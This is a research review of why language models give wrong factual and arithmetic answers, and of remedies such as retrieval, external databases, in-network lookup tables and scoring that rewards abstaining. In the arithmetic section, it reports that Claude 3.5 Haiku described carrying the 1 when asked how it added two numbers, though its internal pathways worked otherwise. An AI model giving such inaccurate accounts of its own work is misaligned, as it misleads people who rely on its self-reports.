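Leading models encode nearly every fact in one test, yet the number of parameters still limits scores in another. The tests cover different parts of the long tail. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models had probably stored, taking them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers probably favour Wikipedia in training data, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the subjects of the least-viewed pages in the sample have their own article. Li's most obscure questions include some about computer scientists whose work has only 10–50 citations. A model could encode 98% of Calderon's facts and very few of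 those needed for Li's most obscure questions.

Li's scores do not separate encoding from recall, so some of the advantage of larger models may come from better recall. Li also compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the scores of 18, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Some models lost points because they declined more questions when thinking. On average, thinking helped most in the third and fourth of the seven tiers of obscurity and not at all in the seventh, as one would expect if models have stored many of the moderately obscure facts but few of the most obscure ones.

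The tier at which thinking stops helping depends on the model. On the sixth tier, thinking raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, from 16.5% to 46.4%. A fact that is missing from a small model may be present in a larger one but hard to recall.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers given without thinking, then tested them on facts that this training had not included. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, rose from 30% to 46%. The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made stored answers more likely. On SimpleQA, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters started at 4–5% and did not meaningfully improve. However, Gekhman and colleagues found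 that thinking nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that Qwen3-32B could answer at least once in repeated attempts. This larger model had probably stored more of the answers than the smaller ones.

### Accuracy and false answers in late 2026

Ordinary factuality tests do not distinguish encoding failures from recall failures, but they do show how often current models are right, and how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a closed-book test launched in October 2026 by a company that evaluates AI models, reports three measures:

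- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The false-answer rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not get right. The rest are partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

On this version, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest false-answer rate (4%). Any two of these measures determine the third, so the published figures also show how often the leading models gave wrong answers. Asterisks in the table mark figures calculated from the others. The early 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis's original version of the test.

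| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | False-answer rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original, early 2026 | 56% | 40%* | 91%* | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original, early 2026 | 55% | 22%* | 49%* | 33 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro knew no more than Gemini 3 Pro by this measure, yet gave about half as many wrong answers. A low false-answer rate does not prove that a model knows the facts, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong. On a later results page for the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

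When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The highest accuracy on the original version rose from 56% in early 2026 to 67% before October. Scores on v1.1 are not directly comparable with these, because it dropped questions that had become too easy.

Accuracy has also risen on other tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two models differed mainly in recall on Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts. SimpleQA's facts are harder, so better encoding may have contributed more to the gain there.

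Accuracy can rise simply because a model attempts more questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

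## Tests of errors on tasks that follow rules

A model that never stored the name of a band's bassist cannot work it out, but it can work out a sum it never stored by applying the rules of addition. A transformer with 62 trained parameters can add ten-digit numbers, yet language models about a billion times larger still get long sums wrong. A shortage of parameters therefore cannot explain these errors, which have at least three other causes.

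| Cause of the error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The network approximates the rule with many special cases | Subtraction by a collection of narrow patterns | Switch off the neurons for one kind of case and see whether mainly those cases fail |
| The task hides an arbitrary lookup | Counting the letters inside a token | Put the missing information in the prompt |
| The network follows the rule but slips | A missed carry in a long sum | See whether each extra step lowers accuracy by the same factor |

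### How language models add small numbers

The curvature edit damaged arithmetic in OLMo-2 but could not show whether the model had stored the answers or calculated them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do something in between. They studied Llama 3 8B most closely, using problems such as 226 − 68 in which both numbers and the answer lay between 0 and 1,000. The model represents each of these numbers as a single token.

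About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to produce most of the right answers for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to simple properties of the inputs, such as an even first number. Many small contributions added up to a specific answer such as 158, which no single neuron picked out. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons to patterns of this kind, which they call heuristics.

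They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristics than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from missing heuristics. However, the heuristics that matched the problems it got wrong supported the correct answer slightly less.

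In Pythia 6.9B, the heuristics already produced most of the correct answers at the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there. More training did not replace them with a single rule. Small transformers that grokked modular addition did lose their memorized answers, but they were trained only on that task.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the equivalent of an entry in a one-digit addition table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described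 carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The model used the same table entry in text that contained no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helped it predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A general method can therefore include stored entries, just as written addition relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums. The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model, however, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

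Other studies describe a process closer to written addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for the digits in different positions, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a sequence of processing stages in Llama 3 8B. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both got 100% of simple additions right, while OLMo 2 7B got 99% and Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%. On small numbers, a good set of special cases can be as accurate as a rule, and there are almost no errors left for extra parameters to remove.

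### Slips in long sums

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

Most of the errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these types made up 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

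Close carry errors look like slips in written addition, but a model that only estimated each carry would also go wrong mainly in borderline columns. The pattern of errors across a long sum gives more information. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting n of them right is

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. A model that got 2% of them wrong would complete such a sum without a carry error about 67% of the time. To reach 99%, it would have to cut its error rate per carry to 0.05%. A large improvement on single steps can therefore leave long sums unreliable.

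Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then counted how many carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, so their errors were not fully independent.

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The model was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. Giving every digit its own token would not necessarily reduce these errors, because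 the models that appear to do this made more misalignment errors overall.

Bigger models generally did better, but none came close to a calculator's accuracy on very long numbers. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python program, and its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying its result. Bie and colleagues think that training aimed at addition could probably fix these errors too, but they did not test this or measure how thinking affects accuracy. In principle, thinking can split a long sum into one-digit sums that models rarely get wrong, though each extra step could introduce another error.

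### Counting the letters in DEEPSEEK

In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and each token reaches the network as an item in its vocabulary, not as a row of letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for the word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. A model could therefore store how often each letter occurs in each token, then look up the counts and add them. The addition follows a rule, but the stored counts are largely arbitrary facts.

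The spellings of a model's tokens would take up little space. For a vocabulary of 100,000 six-letter tokens, at 4.7 bits per letter, they come to about 2.8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit in 1.4 million parameters, a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-V3's total. The problem is more likely that ordinary text rarely spells out words, so a model has few chances to learn which letters its tokens contain or to practise counting letters.

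DeepSeek-R1 wrote the word out letter by letter while thinking, so it only had to compare each letter with D. The model must already have stored the spelling, and thinking let it use that knowledge one step at a time. Kalai and colleagues report that R1 counts letters reliably, and they attribute V3's mistake to a poor model rather than a missing arbitrary fact. A model with tools doesn't need to look up the spelling at all, because a line of code can count the characters directly.

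Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from tokens. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, all of which answered without the long thinking that R1 uses.

| Model | Count a letter | Find its first position | Find its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 43% | 27% |
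| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 58% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 21% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 34% | 21% |

Model size did not reliably predict how well models counted letters, since Mistral-7B beat a model ten times larger. Errors were more likely with longer words and higher correct counts, but the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered (average correlation −0.05). For finding a letter's position, the length of the token that contained it mattered more. This may be because models store which letters a token contains more reliably than where they are. All seven models received tokens, so the comparison cannot show how well they would count if they received single letters.

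Counting can also fail when spelling is not the obstacle. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models to count the items in a list. Every model did better on random strings than on the comparison lists, even when the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 12 for 85% of 11-item lists. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer, usually 1, to most letter-counting questions, whatever the word. Spelling out the word would not be enough for a model that gives a typical number instead of counting.

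### The lookup table theory

These failures could all be signs of a more general limit. In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at tasks similar enough to some in its training data and fails at all others. Cunningham argues that models have seen far more data than any person but generalize less well from it, so they should do badly on rare tasks. For example, a typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules, but the gap should be much larger for a typical model.

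The theory allows that a model can do a rare task if the task splits into common ones. Few people have ever asked a model to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, but a model can do each part separately. This exception makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can explain any success by saying that the task consisted of familiar parts, unless the theory specifies in advance how similar a task must be to familiar ones. The same essay also makes a weaker claim that is easier to check, which is that rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's.

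In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules of chess fixed and varied how familiar the positions were. Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Less familiar positions came after ten random moves by each side, and unfamiliar ones had pieces placed at random. The table shows how often two models, with thinking off or at its lowest setting, proposed an illegal move.

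| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules for a legal move are the same in all three groups, so a model that applied them reliably should not show such a steep rise. Notation explains part of the Claude result, since almost half of its illegal moves were not written in standard notation. But the general pattern also appeared when Pleiss and colleagues checked the moves in a second notation. Random positions differ from normal ones in more than familiarity, and the study did not compare the models with human players.

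Thinking helped GPT-5 in every group. Pleiss and colleagues measured the value each move lost in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Thinking reduced the average loss from about 846 to 299 in unfamiliar positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. They stress that the relative improvement was smaller in unfamiliar positions, even though GPT-5 used five times as many tokens there. They suggest that thinking mainly helps a model use what it has memorized. But thinking removed most of the loss in unfamiliar positions, which is hard to explain if thinking only helps the model recall old games.

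Transformers can learn which chess moves are legal. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million parameters on chess alone, and it consistently chose legal moves in situations very unlike its training data. It adapted less well to Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and programs that search ahead played that variant better. General-purpose models therefore do not need more parameters to play legally, though they may need more varied chess data. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that using a program to check proposed moves also made language models substantially more accurate on chess puzzles and more likely to play legally.

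### New rules and altered problems

A chmess test changes the rules themselves. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) replaced a known mathematical rule in each problem with a false one and told the models to use it. Accuracy collapsed for two maths models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, as the theory predicts. Larger and newer models do much better with unfamiliar rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 invented games whose rules players have to work out. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat only 18 of them unaided but 69 when the prompt described the rules.

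In *Witness* (2026), a similar set of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 solved every level once it had the rules. The rule descriptions also raised the scores of smaller models trained on such games, but these models often ran out of tokens before writing a plan. An older study, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, found that larger pretrained models relied more on rules when generalizing from examples in the prompt.

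A strong model can therefore apply a rule that it has never seen before, but it often fails to discover the rule. This failure is a fourth cause of error, and stating the rule in the prompt tests for it. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system, running on Claude Opus 5, that played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and wrote the rules it discovered as programs. Two tests of these rules gave results that a list of positions the system had already seen could not have produced. On altered layouts of one game, the rules correctly predicted the next layout in all 4,160 cases. When the experimenters changed how another game worked, the rules flagged all 4,031 of the resulting moves as inconsistent with the original game.

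Tests that make small changes to familiar problems give weaker evidence for the theory than they once seemed to. GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school maths problems, lowered the scores of 25 older models, and its creators concluded that the models did not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for code.

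### Open problems and backward chess

The strongest evidence against a literal reading of the theory comes from research mathematics, because nobody can have put the solution to an open problem in the training data. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and released hundreds of research manuscripts the next month. AI systems have also produced machine-checked proofs of other open problems this year. Even if such a proof combines many familiar steps, choosing and ordering them was the unsolved part, so a theory that counts this as lookup no longer rules out much.

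The weaker claim about rarity has more support. Pricope tested GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model that has contributed to mathematical research, on retrograde chess, where the solver works out which moves must have led to a given position. In an initial screening of 58 problems without tools, the model failed at least one of two attempts on 47. Pricope then chose 12 problems, mostly ones the model had found hard. On these, it gave the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 with code. Since the selection favoured problems the model had failed without tools, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

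In one attempt, Astra constructed a legal game of 47 single moves and concluded that the 45-move game the problem asked for was impossible because a pawn blocked the bishop's path. Astra had treated one possible order of moves as the only one. In the published solution, the bishop passes through that square before the pawn arrives.

Pricope suggests that training data contain too few worked explanations of this kind of reasoning, since online archives often give only the problem and the final moves. That would fit the lookup table theory, but nobody has measured how many such explanations Astra trained on. Rarity may not be the only reason. At the same setting, Astra's rating in ordinary chess was 1531, far below that of a master, though ordinary chess is one of the best-documented games.

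## Trials of remedies other than a larger model

A calculator can replace a model's unreliable addition, but no program can compute a birthday that the model never stored. Developers who don't want to enlarge the model can train it further on the missing facts, give it access to a document or database, attach a lookup table that needs little compute, or train it to abstain when it lacks the answer.

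### Training on new facts

Fine-tuning on new facts is meant to remove coverage errors, but it can cause errors on other questions. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and others in which simple fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of false answers and later raised it. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's memory of old facts, as it did in the experiments with invented biographies. When a fact changes, such as the name of a company's chief executive, the model would need another round of training.

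### Reading a document before answering

In retrieval, a search program finds passages related to the question and puts them in the model's prompt. The model can then take the answer from a passage, even if the fact was missing from its training data, or it stored the fact imprecisely or cannot recall it. Wang and colleagues' bound on coverage and compression errors does not apply here, because it assumes that the model answers without looking anything up.

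Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, gave a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each prompt. Its accuracy at filling in a missing word in short statements, such as a person's occupation, rose from 28.4% to 75.8%. When it wrote biographies, its factual precision score rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. Small models often made poor use of the articles, and irrelevant text could distract them.

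Training can make a small model better at searching. *Search From the Start* (2026) introduces search during pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. It reports that a 400-million-parameter model trained this way and allowed to search answered questions better on average than SmolLM3-3B did without search, with about 6,700 times less pretraining computation. Only the smaller model could search, so the result measures the value of search, not how much each model knew. The smaller model also adjusted more readily to evidence that contradicted facts from its training.

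Retrieval still leaves errors when the search fails or the model misreads the retrieved page. Suppose a search finds the right page for 90% of questions, and the model reads that page correctly 95% of the time. When the search fails, the model answers correctly from memory 20% of the time. It will then get 87.5% of all questions right. Failed searches account for 8 percentage points of the errors and misreading for 4.5.

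A model may also fail to use a page that is available. *The Library Theorem* (2026) gave a model the same tools and index for different kinds of content. The model followed the retrieval procedure for random strings, which it could not have memorized, but it often answered from memory when the content was familiar encyclopedia material, and its accuracy on that material collapsed in the larger tests. In one setting, the model read no pages of data in most trials. Search also doesn't help much with miscalculations, such as a wrong letter count.

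### Models that leave facts to a database

Retrieval usually adds documents to a model that already uses capacity to store facts. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep many facts out of the parameters from the start. They used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries. An entry might link Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. In the training text, they put a database query and its result just before each marked fact.

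The training program left the returned values out of the loss, so training did not reward the model for predicting them from memory. The model still had to learn when to make a query and how to word it. When the finished model writes a query, a search program finds the closest match in the database and adds its value to the text. The model then continues from there.

A model with 382 million parameters trained this way scored 31.9% for factual precision in biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The two smaller models did about equally well on five tests of language understanding, so leaving out the facts did not visibly harm that ability. At 2 bits per parameter, 382 million parameters could hold only about 14 bits for each fact in the database, even if they stored nothing else.

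The database does not remove all errors, as the biography score shows. The model can write a wrong query, the search can return a poor match, and some facts do not fit the database's format. Zhao and colleagues found that the model predicted text better when given perfect queries and results than when it wrote its own queries. Giving GPT-2 whole articles worked better than the database on the missing-word test, though not on biographies. The models in that comparison had different training data.

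*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao et al., 2026) replaced written database queries with lists of numbers that the model produces directly. With 360 million parameters and a database, the model scored about as well as GPT-4o mini on the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified. An external store can therefore correct errors on rare facts that would otherwise take far more parameters to remove.

Other designs differ in where the facts come from and how strongly they discourage memorization. *KARLA* (2026) generates training examples from a database the user already has. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text with anonymized names. This gives them little chance to learn facts about particular people or places and encourages them to rely on the text supplied with a question.

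### A lookup table inside the network

A built-in table adds storage with little extra computation per token and is meant to reduce compression errors. It cannot remove coverage errors, because the table is trained on the same text as the rest of the network.

DeepSeek's Engram uses the last two or three tokens to choose rows from its tables. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) describes a simple form of this addressing in a related module called Chorus. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, Chorus treats the token numbers as digits in base 8,001, divides the result by the number of rows, and uses the remainder as the address. Tokens 17 and 42 give 17 × 8,001 + 42 = 136,059, so in a table with 10,007 rows the address is 5,968.

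Tokens 18 and 2,048 lead to the same row, so the two phrases would share it. In a second table with 10,009 rows, the phrases have different addresses, 5,942 and 5,940. Using several tables helps the network distinguish phrases that share a row in one of them. Engram uses a different formula and eight tables for each phrase length.

The fetched rows do not depend on the wider context, so the network must decide how much of them to use. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, calculate a gate between 0 and 1:

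gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h and k are lists of d numbers, where h represents the text so far and k comes from the fetched rows. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The network first rescales both lists to a standard size. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate and adds the result to its internal state, so the gate can suppress rows that do not fit the context.

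The model fetches the same number of rows for each token, however large the table is. The rows' addresses depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the network needs them. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, fetching rows this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%.

Earlier memory layers also added large stores to a network. They generally look up entries by comparing the network's internal state with stored keys, rather than by calculating an address from the tokens. Kocur cites a 2025 study by Berges and others in which such layers outperformed dense models that used more than twice the computation.

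Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, the researchers removed 17 of the 72 experts that the router could choose from in each layer. They also trained a model with a larger table and the same number of active parameters. The results table gives scores in per cent.

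| Test | No table, 26.7 billion parameters | Table, 26.7 billion parameters | Larger table, 39.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, rare facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA, facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic problems | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

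At equal size, the table hardly changed recall of rare facts but raised the reasoning score by 5 points. The small factual gain is consistent with the bit count, because moving parameters from experts to a table does not add storage. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the early layers having less work to do. An ordinary model may need several layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. The internal states at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

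With the table switched off, the trained model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading-comprehension tests. A model of the same size without a table had nearly the same factual scores as the full model, so the drop does not show that the table had added that much knowledge. Training had apparently put facts in the table that would otherwise have gone into the experts. The network had also never trained with the table switched off, which may have made the drop larger.

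### Tables in released models

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA score from 52.4% to 15.6%. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar table, by 12.9 points.

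Chen and colleagues also stored the numbers in DeepSeek's tables with about 1 bit each instead of 8. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points on questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on those about the most popular quarter. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess, as it had before. Its gates were largest on the tokens of the rare title, so errors in those rows had more effect than errors in the rows for common words. Keeping more precision for the lookups with the largest estimated effect reduced the drop in PopQA accuracy to 0.2 points, at about 2.1 bits per number read.

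DeepSeek (2026) reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified. The older V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 30.1%, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 55.2%. V4.1-Flash is also between them in total size. The training data and other parts of the design also changed, so these scores cannot show how much the tables contributed.

Tables do not help every network. Kocur trained small models on Polish text printed before 1918 and found that each parameter in the added module, a table and its connections, replaced at most 0.31 parameters of an ordinary network, judged by loss on new text. One model with 47 million ordinary parameters and about a billion in the module had a higher loss than an ordinary model with 107 million parameters. On a quiz of 688 questions, the module clearly helped at one of five model sizes, but the differences overall were about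 as large as those between two training runs of the same model. Kocur trained the models on only a fifth of the available text, in a single pass, so facts may have appeared too few times to be stored in the tables.

*Think Twice* (2026) describes two other models in which training closed the gates on the tables, so the models stopped using them. The developer then removed the tables with almost no loss in performance. The tables may have been redundant because the early layers of these models already combined neighbouring tokens.

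### How much reasoning needs stored facts

If a model can look facts up, developers could in principle build a small reasoning model that stores few of them. The model would have to reason with so few stored facts, detect when it needs another, and use that fact once it is supplied.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested these requirements on eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They interrupted unsuccessful reasoning at several points and let the model continue repeatedly. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they attributed the failure to execution. If none did, they attributed it to a lack of accessible knowledge.

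At points where no continuation succeeded, asking the model to check its work helped only modestly. Giving it relevant information from a stronger model helped much more, while unrelated information helped little. These apparent knowledge failures were much more common in science than in mathematics, so a small model with few facts seems more practical for mathematics. DeepSeek reports a similar limit for V4.1-Flash, which matched leading models on many agent tasks but trailed much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

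Smaller models also made less use of the information they received, so a database does not fully compensate for a small reasoning model. The experiment cannot measure exactly how much reasoning depends on arbitrary facts, because a model that failed in every continuation may have lacked a method rather than a fact, and the stronger model's hints could supply either.

Training can improve a small model's use of outside help. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to query larger models for information while it reasoned. The larger models received its queries but not the original problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the share that the small model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%, compared with 42% for an unaided 14-billion-parameter model. The small model still relied on very large models for what it lacked, and those models could both reason and recall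 facts.

### Scoring and the option not to answer

When neither its parameters nor a search provides an answer, a model can output "I don't know". This replaces a false answer with no answer, whether the false one would have come from a coverage error, a compression error or a failure of recall.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the expected score of a guess is its probability of being right. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. A model that has searched for an answer without success has the same incentive to guess.

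They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected scores, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

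| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1, threshold 50% | Penalty 3, threshold 75% | Penalty 9, threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the confidence threshold in their instructions, so that one model could adjust its behaviour to each threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that often abstains may score best under one penalty and a model that usually answers may score best under another. The paper proposes this scoring rule but does not test whether training with it would work.

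Artificial Analysis's net score already deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 leads without a penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half a point.

A model can also give fewer false answers without gaining knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so compared with Gemini 3 Pro, though Google may have done more than train it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human or AI feedback has reduced false answers, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

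A model that abstains when unsure usually gives fewer right answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with full confidence, has an even chance on 20, and has a 5% chance on the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets about 71 right and 29 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it answers just the 60. This removes all the errors but also about 11 correct guesses, and it adds no facts to the model.
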